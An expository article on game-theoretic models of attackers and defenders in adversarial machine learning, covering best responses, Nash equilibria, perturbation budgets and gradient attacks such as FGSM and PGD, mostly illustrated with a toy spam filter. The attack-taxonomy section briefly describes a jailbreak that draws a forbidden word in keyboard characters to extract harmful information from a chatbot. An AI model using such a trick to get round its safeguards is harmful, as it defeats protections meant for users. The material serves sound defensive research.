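# Best responses and Nash equilibria between attackers and defenders of machine learning systems

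## The attacker, the defender and the game they play

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. Many researchers describe the conflict with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes also depend on what others decide. The players are a defender, who chooses a model, a filter or a way of responding to prompts, and an attacker, who chooses how to change inputs, training data or prompts to make the model fail. Some papers call the defender the learner or the classifier, and the attacker the adversary or the data generator. Most of the theory uses two concepts. A best response is a strategy that no other allowed strategy beats, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other.

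### Classifiers, losses and risks

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter has two categories, and an image classifier may have ten or a thousand. Write h for the classifier, x for an input and y for its true label, so that h(x) is the label the classifier gives. A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The simplest, the 0/1 loss, equals 1 when h(x) differs from y and 0 when they agree. The risk of a classifier is its average loss over the inputs it will meet. With the 0/1 loss this is just the probability of an error:

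R(h) = Pr[ h(X) ≠ Y ]

where (X, Y) is a randomly drawn input together with its label.

Suppose every email is reduced to a whole-number spam score. Five legitimate emails score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and five spam emails score 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9. A filter that blocks everything above 5 makes no errors, so its risk is 0. A filter that blocks everything above 4 also catches all the spam but blocks one legitimate email. That is one error in ten emails, so its risk is 0.1.

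The calculation assumes that tomorrow's emails will look like today's. Spammers see to it that they don't.

### Three kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks partly by when they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a deployed model so that the model gets it wrong. For example, researchers have put black and white stickers on road signs to fool a sign classifier. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In a data poisoning attack, the attacker controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies examples so that the model learns the wrong thing. The first known cases, from 2006 and 2008, involved computer worm signature generators and spam filters.

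In a direct prompting attack, a user attacks a language model through the text they type. One form, the jailbreak, aims to get around restrictions on the model's output. For example, attackers have obtained harmful information from a chatbot by drawing a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, even though the chatbot correctly censored the same word in plain English.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

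The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as having at least two players, a set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player. A strategy is a complete choice, so an attacker's strategy against an image classifier is a rule for what to do with every photograph, not a single doctored photograph. A payoff is a number that a player tries to maximize. Much of the machine learning literature uses costs instead, which players try to minimize. A cost is a payoff with the sign reversed.

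The strategy sets depend on the attack. In an evasion game, the defender chooses from a family of classifiers, such as all linear filters on word counts, and the attacker chooses from a family of rules for altering inputs. Both sets are usually infinite. Poisoning games can be much smaller. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) studies federated learning, in which many participants (here, vehicles) train one model together. In its game, the attacker chooses only whether to attack, and the defender chooses only whether to deploy a defence.

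For language models, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sets up a game in which the attacker's strategy is a policy for generating prompts and the defender's is a policy for answering any prompt it receives. A reward model, a separate model that scores text, rates each prompt and its answer together on a scale from −1 to 1.

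### The perturbation budget and adversarial risk

A realistic model of an evasion attacker has to limit how much the attacker can change inputs, because the game would be pointless without a limit. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) explains why with the example of a house sale. A surveyor uses a model to value houses, and houses near a railway station fetch more. The owner of a house 4 km from the station therefore gains by understating the distance. If the owner could claim any distance, the best lie would be that the house is next to the station, but any surveyor would notice it. A smaller lie raises the valuation and goes unnoticed.

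For images, the limit is usually a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make to an input, which is meant to be small enough that people don't notice it. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) give typical values for CIFAR, a standard family of small colour photographs: 0.031 if the budget caps the change to each pixel value separately, and 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 if it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. These caps are approximations, because nobody can write down the exact set of changes that people fail to see.

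Now let φ be an attack, a rule that turns an input x with true label y into an altered input φ(x, y). The rule respects the budget if the distance between φ(x, y) and x never exceeds ε. The adversarial risk of classifier h under attack φ is the expected error after the alteration:

R(h, φ) = Pr[ h(φ(X, Y)) ≠ Y ]

The toy filter blocks emails that score above 5, and the attacker can lower the score of any spam email by at most 1. Legitimate emails keep their scores because their senders have no reason to help the attacker. The attacker's best move is to lower both spam emails that score 6 to 5, which gets them through. The filter then misclassifies two of the ten emails, so the adversarial risk is 0.2. With a budget of 2, the spam email that scores 7 also gets through, and the risk rises to 0.3.

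Some authors use "adversarial risk" for a quantity that depends on the classifier alone. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021), for instance, defines it as the worst loss within distance ε of each input, averaged over the inputs. This equals R(h, φ) when φ is the most damaging attack against h. The two-argument version is more useful for game theory because it keeps the two players' choices separate.

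A budget caps the attacker's changes but does not penalize those below the cap. Pinot and colleagues keep the budget and add a penalty for the attacker. The penalty grows either with the share of inputs the attacker alters or with the average distance the attacker moves them. The first version represents constraints such as a limit on how often the attacker can query the classifier.

### Zero-sum games

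The simplest assumption about payoffs is that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Such a game is zero-sum. In the evasion game the attacker's payoff is then R(h, φ) and the defender's is −R(h, φ), so that a single function describes what both players are after. The defender who prepares for the worst solves

minimise over h the maximum over φ of R(h, φ)

which means choosing the classifier whose error stays lowest when the attacker picks the most damaging attack on that particular classifier.

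Liu and colleagues' game has the same structure but uses the reward model's score instead of the risk. The defender tries to raise the expected score and the attacker tries to lower it. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) defines the defender's payoff on image classifiers as accuracy under attack and the attacker's as 1 minus that accuracy. These payoffs sum to 1 rather than 0, but the game still counts as zero-sum because adding a constant to a payoff doesn't change either player's preferences.

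### General-sum games and the spam case

Real attackers rarely care about the defender's error rate for its own sake. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), Brückner and Scheffer give the example of email, where the operator of a spam filter wants few errors and a spammer wants revenue. These aims conflict, but one side's gain need not equal the other's loss, so the game is called general-sum.

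Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, had already written down payoffs that show where the conflict stops. These are the signs they take as typical:

| Email | Filter's decision | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Delivered | Negative | Positive |
| Spam | Blocked | Positive | Negative |
| Legitimate | Delivered | Positive | Zero |
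| Legitimate | Blocked | Negative | Zero |

The players are opponents only on spam. Blocking a legitimate invoice hurts the defender but does nothing for the spammer. The attacker also loses something with each feature of an email it changes, and stops when the loss exceeds the value of getting past the filter. A spammer will not rewrite an advertisement so thoroughly that it no longer sells anything. The zero-sum game leaves out these losses, so a delivered page of gibberish counts as a full success for the attacker.

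The poisoning game between vehicles is also not zero-sum, because each side has its own costs. The attacker's payoff is its gain from the attack, which is smaller if the defender has deployed a defence, minus the cost of attacking. The defender's payoff is the amount by which the defence reduces that gain, minus the cost of defending. When both sides spend money and the attack achieves little, both are worse off than if neither had acted, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game.

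Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) argue in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* that the zero-sum assumption is often too pessimistic, because it prepares the defender for an attacker who wants to do damage when the actual attacker is a fraudster who wants a profit. A spam filter designed under that assumption could block legitimate email to guard against attacks that no spammer would find profitable. A general-sum game, however, requires a guess about the attacker's payoff, and the guess may be wrong. The zero-sum solution needs no such guess and, as Brückner and Scheffer note, gives the lowest upper bound on the defender's losses that holds whatever the attacker does. It therefore seems better suited to cases where the attacker's motives are unknown or a single failure would do serious harm.

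### Pure strategies, mixed strategies and simultaneous choice

A pure, or deterministic, strategy is a single choice made without chance, such as one particular classifier or one rule for altering images. A mixed, or randomised, strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock is a pure strategy, and rolling a die to choose each throw is a mixed one. A defender can mix by keeping two image classifiers and tossing a coin to choose which one labels each incoming image. An attacker can mix by moving the same image in one direction half the time and in another direction the other half. The players compare expected payoffs, which are averages over all the coin tosses.

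Mixing can help a defender because an attacker who knows the odds still does not know which classifier will receive the next image. A majority vote among the same two or three classifiers, however, is a single pure strategy, because it always gives the same answer to the same image. Language models, by contrast, normally draw their words at random, and the policies in the game of Liu and colleagues are randomised from the start.

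Players choose simultaneously when neither knows the other's decision when making their own, even if one decides earlier. For example, a spammer and a filter that has been running for a month still choose simultaneously in this sense if the spammer has no way of finding out how the filter works. Spammers often can find out, however. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, report that most work in the area regards games with a first and a second mover as more realistic. The basic definitions nevertheless come from the simultaneous game.

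### Where the approach came from

Game theory is older than machine learning; John von Neumann published his theory of parlour games in 1928. Researchers brought the two together in work on spam filtering. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues defined classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary. They proved that a Nash equilibrium exists in a special case, left the general question open, and worked instead with a short sequence of moves: a filter that assumes no attack, the best attack on it, and the best filter against that attack.

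Brückner and Scheffer gave an early formal treatment of the simultaneous game in 2009. The defender picks the parameters of a linear model while the attacker picks a table of changes to the emails, and each has its own cost function. They restricted both players to pure strategies and asked when the game has exactly one equilibrium. Interest in image classifiers grew after 2013, when two research groups independently found an efficient way to compute adversarial examples for neural networks.

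Brückner and colleagues point out that an optimal action is not well defined when each player's payoff depends on both players' choices. If the stream of emails were fixed, as in ordinary machine learning, the best filter would be the one with the lowest risk.

In the toy filter, suppose the spammer can lower an email's score by 1 with a little effort, and that a delivered email is worth more than that effort. If the spammer leaves the emails alone, the defender does best to block scores above 5. The spammer's best response is to rewrite the two emails that score 6. The defender then does better to block scores above 4, which makes one error in ten instead of the two that the old filter would make. The rewriting now gets nothing through, so the spammer stops, and blocking scores above 5 is best again. Each choice is the best response to the one before it, but none is best against everything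 the other side might do, so we need another way to define a solution.

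## The best response of each side

Suppose one player's strategy is fixed and the other player knows it. Pinot and colleagues define the other player's best responses as a set. For a classifier h, the set BR(h) contains every attack that does as much damage to h as any allowed attack can do. For an attack φ, the set BR(φ) contains every classifier that makes as few errors under φ as any allowed classifier can:

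φ* is in BR(h) if R(h, φ*) = maximum over φ of R(h, φ)

h* is in BR(φ) if R(h*, φ) = minimum over h of R(h, φ)

If the attacker pays a penalty for altering inputs, it maximises the risk minus the penalty. The defender can ignore the penalty, because the choice of classifier does not affect it.

### Many best responses, one or none

In the toy spam example with a budget of 1, every attack that lowers both 6s to 5 is a best response to the filter that blocks scores above 5. What the attacker does with the other three spam emails doesn't matter, because none of them can reach 5. The attacker can lower or leave each one, so BR(h) contains eight attacks. If each alteration slightly reduces the attacker's payoff, the only best response is to lower the two 6s and leave the other three emails alone.

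The set of best responses can also be empty. Suppose an image lies 0.3 from the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's label changes. The attacker gains 1 for causing an error and loses half the distance it moves the image. If the classifier still labels images on the boundary correctly, the attacker must move the image past it by some distance t, which gives a payoff of 0.85 − 0.5t. Since t must be greater than zero and halving it always improves the payoff, no attack is best. The supremum of the payoffs, the smallest number that none of them exceeds, is 0.85, but no attack reaches it. Pinot and colleagues avoid this problem by counting an input on the boundary as an error.

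The defender can run into the same difficulty. In their game, the defender picks a continuous function and labels each input by the function's sign. Suppose emails are points on a line, an attack has put all the spam at exactly 0, and legitimate emails are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The defender wants a function that is negative at 0 and positive everywhere above it. But a continuous function that is negative at 0 stays negative for some distance, so the filter always blocks some legitimate email. The defender can always make that distance shorter, so no filter is best.

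An approximate best response covers these cases. For a small number γ > 0, an attack is a γ-best response to h if its payoff is within γ of the supremum. A classifier is a γ-best response to φ if its risk is within γ of the infimum, the largest number that no allowed classifier's risk falls below. Such strategies always exist here because payoffs are bounded. In the image example, the attacker can overshoot the boundary by any distance up to 2γ.

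Meunier and colleagues prove that an attacker with a budget and no penalty has an exact best response under three fairly mild conditions. The loss must be bounded, the budget must allow changes of exactly the maximum size, and the loss at each point must be at least as high as any value it approaches nearby. For the 0/1 loss, the last condition again means counting the boundary as an error. The defender's minimum may not exist without further conditions on the family of classifiers.

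Whether the attacker may use its full budget can change the lowest achievable risk. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, give an example with two equally likely inputs from different classes and a budget of exactly half the distance between them. If the attacker may move inputs by the full budget, it can bring both to the midpoint, where any classifier is wrong half the time, so the lowest risk is 1/2. If every move must be strictly shorter than the budget, the two inputs never meet and a classifier can label both perfectly, so the lowest risk is 0. They prove that the two conventions give the same lowest risk for all but at most countably many budgets.

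### The attacker searches one input at a time

An attack is a rule for every possible input, so finding the best one sounds like an enormous problem. But when the classifier is fixed, what the attacker does to one photograph has no effect on the next. The maximisation therefore splits up:

maximum over φ of R(h, φ) = E[ maximum over x′ within ε of X of 1{h(x′) ≠ Y} ]

Here E is the average over inputs and their labels, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The attacker's problem still splits by input if a penalty applies to each input separately, but not if the total number of altered inputs is capped, because the attacker would then have to choose which inputs to alter.

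Pinot and colleagues use this split to derive the attacker's best responses under their two penalties. Suppose the penalty weight λ is between 0 and 1 and the budget ε is less than 1. Moving an input incurs a penalty, and it gains the attacker nothing if the classifier already gets the input wrong or if the input is too far from the boundary for any allowed change to alter its label. The attacker therefore moves only inputs that the classifier gets right and that lie within ε of the boundary.

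Where the attacker moves an input depends on the penalty. If the penalty is a flat λ for each altered input, a successful attack is worth 1 − λ wherever the input lands, so every point across the boundary and within the budget is equally good (the paper's Lemma 1). If the penalty is λ times the distance moved, the attacker's best response is to move the input to the nearest point on the boundary (Lemma 2). With λ = 0.5, attacking an image 0.3 from the boundary is worth 0.85 if the attacker moves it just to the boundary, but only 0.80 if the attacker moves it 0.4. A curved boundary may have several nearest points, so this best response is not always unique either.

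Under the flat penalty, the attacker's payoff from a best response is

R(h) + (1 − λ) · Pr[ h is right about the input, and the input is within ε of the boundary ]

The first term is the error the classifier would make without an attack, and the second comes entirely from the band around the boundary. Two classifiers with the same ordinary risk can therefore have very different error rates under attack if one has more data in that band.

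For a complicated classifier, the nearest boundary point may be too hard to compute. Pinot and colleagues expect an attacker to settle for a point in a small ball around it, and the best responses under the two penalties are then often the same. With no penalty, the attacker is indifferent about moving inputs it cannot get misclassified, and this indifference affects whether the game has a deterministic equilibrium.

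### A formula for linear classifiers

The best attack on a linear classifier can be written as a formula. The classifier multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight, adds the results to get a total w·x, and predicts class 1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023), the attacker can change each feature by at most ε and tries to raise the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), where y is the correct class. This loss is zero when the total has the correct sign and a size of at least 1, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall.

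If the attacker adds a change δ to x, the quantity y w·x changes by

y w₁δ₁ + y w₂δ₂ + … + y w_dδ_d

The attacker wants this sum to be as low as possible and can choose each δᵢ separately. The lowest possible value of y wᵢδᵢ is −ε|wᵢ|, which the attacker gets by setting δᵢ = −yε·sign(wᵢ). Doing this for every feature gives

δ* = −yε·sign(w)

and y w·x falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The formula does not contain x, so the attacker pushes every input of a given class in the same direction by the same amount.

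Suppose a linear classifier has weights (2, −1) and the attacker can change each coordinate of an input by at most 0.4. The input (1, 0.5), which belongs to class 1, has a weighted total of 1.5 and a hinge loss of zero. The attacker's best response is to change it to (0.6, 0.9), which lowers the total to 0.3 and raises the loss to 0.7. For the input (2, 0.5) of the same class, the same change lowers the total from 3.5 to 2.3, and the loss stays at zero. No allowed change lowers the total further, so the loss is zero whatever the attacker does, and every allowed change is a best response.

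Balcan and colleagues prove that if the loss is positive after the push δ*, then δ* is the only best response for that input, and otherwise any allowed change is a best response. Strictly, uniqueness also requires every weight to be non-zero, because changing a feature with zero weight does not affect the loss.

The set of best responses also depends on the attacker's loss. In the example, the input (1, 0.5) still has a positive total after the attack, so the classifier labels it correctly. An attacker who counts only errors is therefore indifferent among all allowed changes, while one who maximises the hinge loss has exactly one best response.

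### Attacking a classifier that tosses coins

Randomising gives the attacker no advantage against a fixed defender strategy. The expected payoff of a randomised attack is an average of the payoffs of its possible moves, so it cannot exceed the payoff of the best one. As Meunier and colleagues point out, the attacker can therefore always pick a single best move for each input, even if the classifier is randomised.

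An attacker has a reason to randomise only if the defender might adapt to what it does. Suppose the defender uses one classifier 60% of the time and another 40%, and that moving an image to the left fools only the first classifier, while moving it to the right fools only the second. An attacker who always moves the image left succeeds with probability 0.6, while one who tosses a fair coin succeeds with probability 0.5. If the defender used both classifiers equally often, left, right and every mixture of the two would succeed with probability 0.5, so the deterministic attacks would still be among the best responses.

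The formula above gives the attacker's best move against a single linear classifier. But Meunier and colleagues show that finding the best attack on an even mixture of many linear classifiers is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of classifiers grows. The attacker has to find one change that fools as many of the classifiers as possible, and a change that fools one may make another harder to fool.

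### The defender fits the attacked data

Once the attack is fixed, the defender has the more familiar problem of finding the classifier with the lowest error on the altered inputs. A spam filter should therefore block email in regions where the attacked data contain more spam than legitimate email, and deliver it where they contain less.

Pinot and colleagues state this as a property of every best response (Lemma 3). If h is in BR(φ) and labels a region B as class 1, then

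Pr[ Y = 1 | X in B ] ≥ Pr[ Y = −1 | X in B ]

where X is the input after the attack. The same holds with the classes swapped. To prove it, suppose h labels some region as class 1 even though class −1 is more common there. Relabelling that region would remove more errors than it added, so h could not have been a best response. The argument assumes that the defender can relabel one region without touching the rest, which a defender restricted to linear filters, say, cannot do.

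In the toy example, once the attacker has lowered the two 6s to 5, two of the three emails at 5 are spam, so the filter should block that score. A defender who has to use a threshold still blocks everything above 4. A defender who can decide separately for each score has two best responses, because no email scores 6 any more and blocking or allowing that score makes no difference.

The defender may also have a unique best response. Balcan and colleagues add a penalty on large weights to the hinge loss, which gives the defender's objective exactly one minimum for each fixed attack. Randomising does not help either side when the other's strategy is fixed. For the defender, Meunier and colleagues prove that mixtures of classifiers cannot achieve a lower risk than single classifiers on any fixed data distribution.

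Building a classifier that is best against all attacks at once is much harder. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) explains that choosing the best label point by point no longer works, because the label at one point affects the attacker's options at every point within ε of it. Relabelling a region can therefore make nearby points easier to attack. For two classes, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) describes a function that behaves like the probability of class 1 under a certain optimal attack. Assigning class 1 wherever this function exceeds 1/2 gives a classifier with the lowest possible worst-case risk, and so does assigning class 1 wherever it is at least 1/2. This partly restores the point-by-point method, but there is no reason to expect it to work for an arbitrary attack.

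### Strong attacks, borrowed attacks and guarantees

Researchers usually attack neural networks by gradient search. They compute the direction in which the loss rises fastest and change the image in that direction, keeping the change within the budget. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. The attack they find is at most an approximate best response, and sometimes a poor approximation.

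*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a network trained on FGSM attacks using CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. At the end of training, the network classified 94% of FGSM-attacked test images correctly but only 1.5% of images attacked with ten steps of PGD. It classified only 75% of unaltered images correctly, so an FGSM attacker would have caused more errors by leaving the images alone. A best response can never do worse than no attack, so any reported robustness figure can easily be checked against the accuracy on unaltered images.

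An attack designed for one model need not be a best response to another. Suppose the attacker can lower spam scores by up to 2. One best response to the filter that blocks above 5 is to lower the spam at 6, 6 and 7 to exactly 5. Against a filter that blocks above 4, this attack gets no spam through, and the risk is 0.1 because the filter blocks the one legitimate email that scores 5. An attacker who knew about the stricter filter would lower the two 6s to 4 and raise the risk to 0.3. Lowering every spam score by the full 2 is a best response to both filters, but an attacker who is penalised for larger changes has no reason to go that far. Pinot and colleagues prove that, in their penalised game, an attacker who must choose without knowing the classifier always does strictly worse than one who can tailor the attack to it.

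A worst-case guarantee is a number c such that R(h, φ) ≤ c for every allowed attack φ, so c is an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The risk caused by any one allowed attack is a lower bound, and the risk caused by an exact best response equals the worst-case risk.

The defender's best response to one attack, by contrast, guarantees nothing about other attacks. A filter that blocks 5 and everything from 7 up but delivers 6 is a best response to the attack that lowers the 6s to 5, with a risk of 0.1. If the attacker instead leaves the 6s alone and lowers the 7 to 6, three spam emails get through and the risk rises to 0.4. The first attack left no emails at 6, so the defender had no evidence about whether to block that score.

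### Maximising a stand-in for the error

A more basic problem for gradient search is that the 0/1 loss is flat everywhere except at the boundary, where it jumps from 0 to 1, so it gives the search no direction. In practice both players use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A common one is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label. With logarithms to base 2, cross-entropy is never below the 0/1 loss, because when the classifier is wrong, it assigns the true label a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least 1.

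Robey and colleagues point out that an upper bound on the error helps the defender but not the attacker. The defender can force the error down by lowering the bound far enough, but the error may stay at zero when the attacker raises the bound.

They illustrate this with two sets of class probabilities, adapted here to ten classes. Suppose one change to an image leaves the true class with probability 0.11, one other class with 0.09 and the remaining eight with 0.10 each. The classifier is very unsure but still right, and the cross-entropy is 3.18. Another change gives the true class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. The classifier is then wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 1.03. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first change and fails, even though the second would have succeeded.

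An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss an attack that would succeed, as an example from Robey and colleagues shows. A linear classifier gives an input (x₁, x₂) the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ for classes 1, 2 and 3, and predicts the class with the highest score. The input (0, −1) belongs to class 1 and has scores 1, 0 and 0. The attacker can move it a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. To maximise cross-entropy, the attacker moves it to (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the prediction is still correct. Moving the original input diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43) instead gives scores of about 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, and the classifier predicts class 3. Cross-entropy is about 1.40 after the first move and 1.33 after the second. The first is higher because it brings the scores of both wrong classes closer to that of the true class, but the attacker only needs one of them to exceed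 it.

Their remedy is to change the attacker's objective. For each wrong class j, the attacker maximises the margin

Mⱼ(x′) = score of class j at x′ − score of the true class at x′

over all x′ within the budget, and then keeps the change with the largest margin. If that margin is positive, the classifier is wrong. If it is negative, no allowed change can fool the classifier. An exact solution is therefore a best response for the 0/1 loss, apart from the question of how to count ties. The defender can go on minimising cross-entropy. The two players now optimise different functions, which is why Robey and colleagues call the training problem non-zero-sum, although the underlying contest over errors is still zero-sum.

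With two classes, cross-entropy rises whenever the margin does, so the two objectives have the same maximisers. With more classes, the maximisers can differ, and correcting for this requires a separate search for each wrong class. For a neural network, each of those searches is still approximate.

Robey and colleagues tested their attack, BETA, on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models available. They compared it with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks with many restarts. Each model's accuracy under BETA was within 0.2 percentage points of its accuracy under AutoAttack, and BETA ran about five times faster on average. AutoAttack found slightly more errors on all nine models, so BETA was not an exact best response.

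The gains for the defender were less clear. Robey and colleagues trained one network against ten-step BETA and another against ten-step PGD, then attacked both with a stronger version of PGD. At the end of training, the BETA-trained network classified 44.1% of the attacked images correctly and the PGD-trained network 42.6%. For the best version of each network saved during training, the figures were 44.3% and 44.4%, respectively. The mismatch can make an attacker miss errors, but in this experiment correcting it did little for a defender who used the best saved version.

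## Equilibrium as a pair of mutual best responses

A best response is defined against a fixed strategy. When both sides choose at once, neither strategy is fixed, so a solution has to specify a strategy for each player that is a best response to the other's. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called such a combination an equilibrium point. His definition allows any number of players, each maximising their own payoff while the others' strategies stay fixed. Researchers write the definition for one attacker and one defender in three ways.

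### Three forms of one definition

Pinot and colleagues use the sets of best responses. A classifier h* and an attack φ* form a Nash equilibrium if

h* is in BR(φ*) and φ* is in BR(h*)

No allowed attack causes more errors in h* than φ* does, and no allowed classifier makes fewer errors under φ* than h* does.

The same condition in terms of payoffs also covers general-sum games. Write u_D for the defender's payoff and u_A for the attacker's. The pair is an equilibrium if

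u_D(h*, φ*) ≥ u_D(h, φ*) for every allowed h

u_A(h*, φ*) ≥ u_A(h*, φ) for every allowed φ

Each line changes one player's strategy and keeps the other's fixed. Together, the lines mean that neither side gains by changing strategy alone; that is, each strategy is a best response to the other.

In a zero-sum evasion game, putting R for the attacker's payoff and −R for the defender's and joining the two lines gives

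R(h*, φ) ≤ R(h*, φ*) ≤ R(h, φ*) for every allowed h and φ

Balcan and colleagues define equilibrium this way for their game with linear classifiers. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) uses the same inequalities for mixed strategies, with probability distributions in place of h and φ. Such a pair is a saddle point of the risk, meaning that φ* maximizes the risk when the classifier is fixed at h*, and h* minimizes it when the attack is fixed at φ*.

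The left-hand inequality guarantees that the worst case for h* is no worse than R(h*, φ*). A general-sum equilibrium gives no such guarantee, because the attacker's equilibrium condition limits only the attacker's own payoff. An attack that gives the attacker no higher payoff than φ* may still hurt the defender more.

The toy spam filter has a saddle point if rewriting emails costs the spammer nothing. The spammer can lower each spam score by at most 1, and these are the risks:

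| Filter | Spammer leaves emails alone | Spammer lowers both 6s to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks above 5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Blocks above 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The equilibrium is the bottom right cell. No allowed attack gets any spam past the filter that blocks above 4, since no spam email can go below 5. Every other threshold makes at least two errors in ten on the rewritten emails. The bottom left cell has the same risk but is not an equilibrium, because when the spammer leaves the emails alone, the defender does better to block above 5 and make no errors.

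### Why the order of minimum and maximum stops mattering

A defender who must choose first, and whose classifier the attacker then sees, can hold the risk down to the minimum over h of the maximum over φ. If the attacker must choose first, the risk is the maximum over φ of the minimum over h. The two numbers can differ, but only in one direction. For any classifier h′ and any attack φ′,

min over h of R(h, φ′) ≤ R(h′, φ′) ≤ max over φ of R(h′, φ)

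The left end does not depend on h′ and the right end does not depend on φ′. Choosing φ′ to make the left end as large as possible, and h′ to make the right end as small as possible, gives

max over φ of min over h of R(h, φ) ≤ min over h of max over φ of R(h, φ)

This inequality, called weak duality, holds in every zero-sum game. The difference between its two sides is the duality gap, which measures how much the defender loses by having to choose first. (Where no strategy reaches a minimum or maximum, the infimum or supremum takes its place.)

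At a saddle point the gap is zero. To see this, follow the chain

min over h of max over φ of R(h, φ)

≤ max over φ of R(h*, φ) = R(h*, φ*) = min over h of R(h, φ*)

≤ max over φ of min over h of R(h, φ)

The first step holds because h* is only one of the classifiers the defender could choose, and the last because φ* is only one of the attacks. The two equalities in the middle are the two halves of the saddle-point condition. The chain therefore proves the reverse of the weak duality inequality, so both sides equal R(h*, φ*). Game theorists call this number the value of the game. In the spam table, the highest risks of the two filters are 0.2 and 0.1, and the smaller is 0.1. The lowest risks against the two attacks are 0 and 0.1, and the larger is also 0.1.

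Meunier and colleagues state that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when the defender's strategy solves the min-max problem, the attacker's solves the max-min problem, and the two values are equal. A zero gap between the values is therefore not enough for an equilibrium. If the defender can approach the best worst-case risk but not reach it, the min-max problem has no solution h*, so no equilibrium exists.

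### Strict and weak equilibria

An equilibrium is strict if each player's strategy is the only best response to the other's, so either player would do worse by switching alone. It is weak if at least one player has another strategy that would do equally well.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* contains a measured example of a strict equilibrium. The attacker in this study has no access to the defender's model, so it designs its altered images on a stand-in model of its own and hopes that they also fool the target. The defender deploys either an ordinary model or a defended one, meaning a model built to withstand adversarial examples. The attacker chooses between an ordinary and a defended stand-in. For an attack method called VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, the targets misclassified these percentages of images on average:

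| Attacker's stand-in | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.55 | 15.68 |
| Defended | 29.82 | 29.47 |

Both players choose defended models in equilibrium. If the attacker switched to an ordinary stand-in, the error would fall from 29.47% to 15.68%. If the defender switched to an ordinary model, it would rise to 29.82%. The defender's margin is only 0.35 percentage points, and it depends on which defended stand-in the attacker uses. The table uses the middle one of three, ranked by robustness. With the least robust one, the error is 22.28% for an ordinary model and 22.61% for a defended one, so the defender would switch to an ordinary model and the pair of defended models would no longer be an equilibrium.

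The spam equilibrium is weak because the spammer gains nothing by rewriting the two emails. If the spammer rewrites them with probability q, the filter that blocks above 5 has an expected risk of 0.2q, while the stricter one always has 0.1. The defender therefore keeps the stricter filter only if q is at least 1/2, but the spammer has no incentive to keep q that high. If rewriting takes even slight effort, the spammer stops, the defender switches back to the looser filter, and the spammer starts rewriting again.

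Pinot and colleagues describe a similar case with two bell curves, one for each class. Suppose the classes are equally common, with averages at −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, and the attacker may move each input by up to 0.5. The best classifier without an attack puts its boundary at 0 and is wrong 15.9% of the time. If the attacker shifts every input by the full 0.5 towards the other class, the averages move to −0.5 and 0.5. The best boundary is still 0, but the error rises to 30.9%. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so the pair is an equilibrium.

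Many of the attacker's moves in this equilibrium cause no errors. For example, moving an input of the upper class from 2 to 1.5 leaves it on the correct side of the boundary. But these moves preserve the shape of each bell curve. If the attacker moved only the inputs it could push across the boundary, the strip on each side of it would lose its inputs from the correct class and gain inputs from the wrong one. The defender would then want to relabel both strips. Pinot and colleagues call the equilibrium trivial because it relies on an attacker with no reason to avoid pointless changes.

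### Approximate equilibria

For a small number γ > 0, a pair (h, φ) is an approximate equilibrium if neither player can gain more than γ by changing alone. In a zero-sum game this means

max over φ′ of R(h, φ′) − R(h, φ) ≤ γ

R(h, φ) − min over h′ of R(h′, φ) ≤ γ

Each strategy is then a γ-best response to the other, and setting γ to zero gives back the exact definition. Adding the two lines gives

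max over φ′ of R(h, φ′) ≤ min over h′ of R(h′, φ) + 2γ

By weak duality, the right-hand side is at most 2γ above the lowest worst-case risk that any allowed classifier can achieve. An approximate equilibrium therefore still gives the defender a nearly optimal guarantee.

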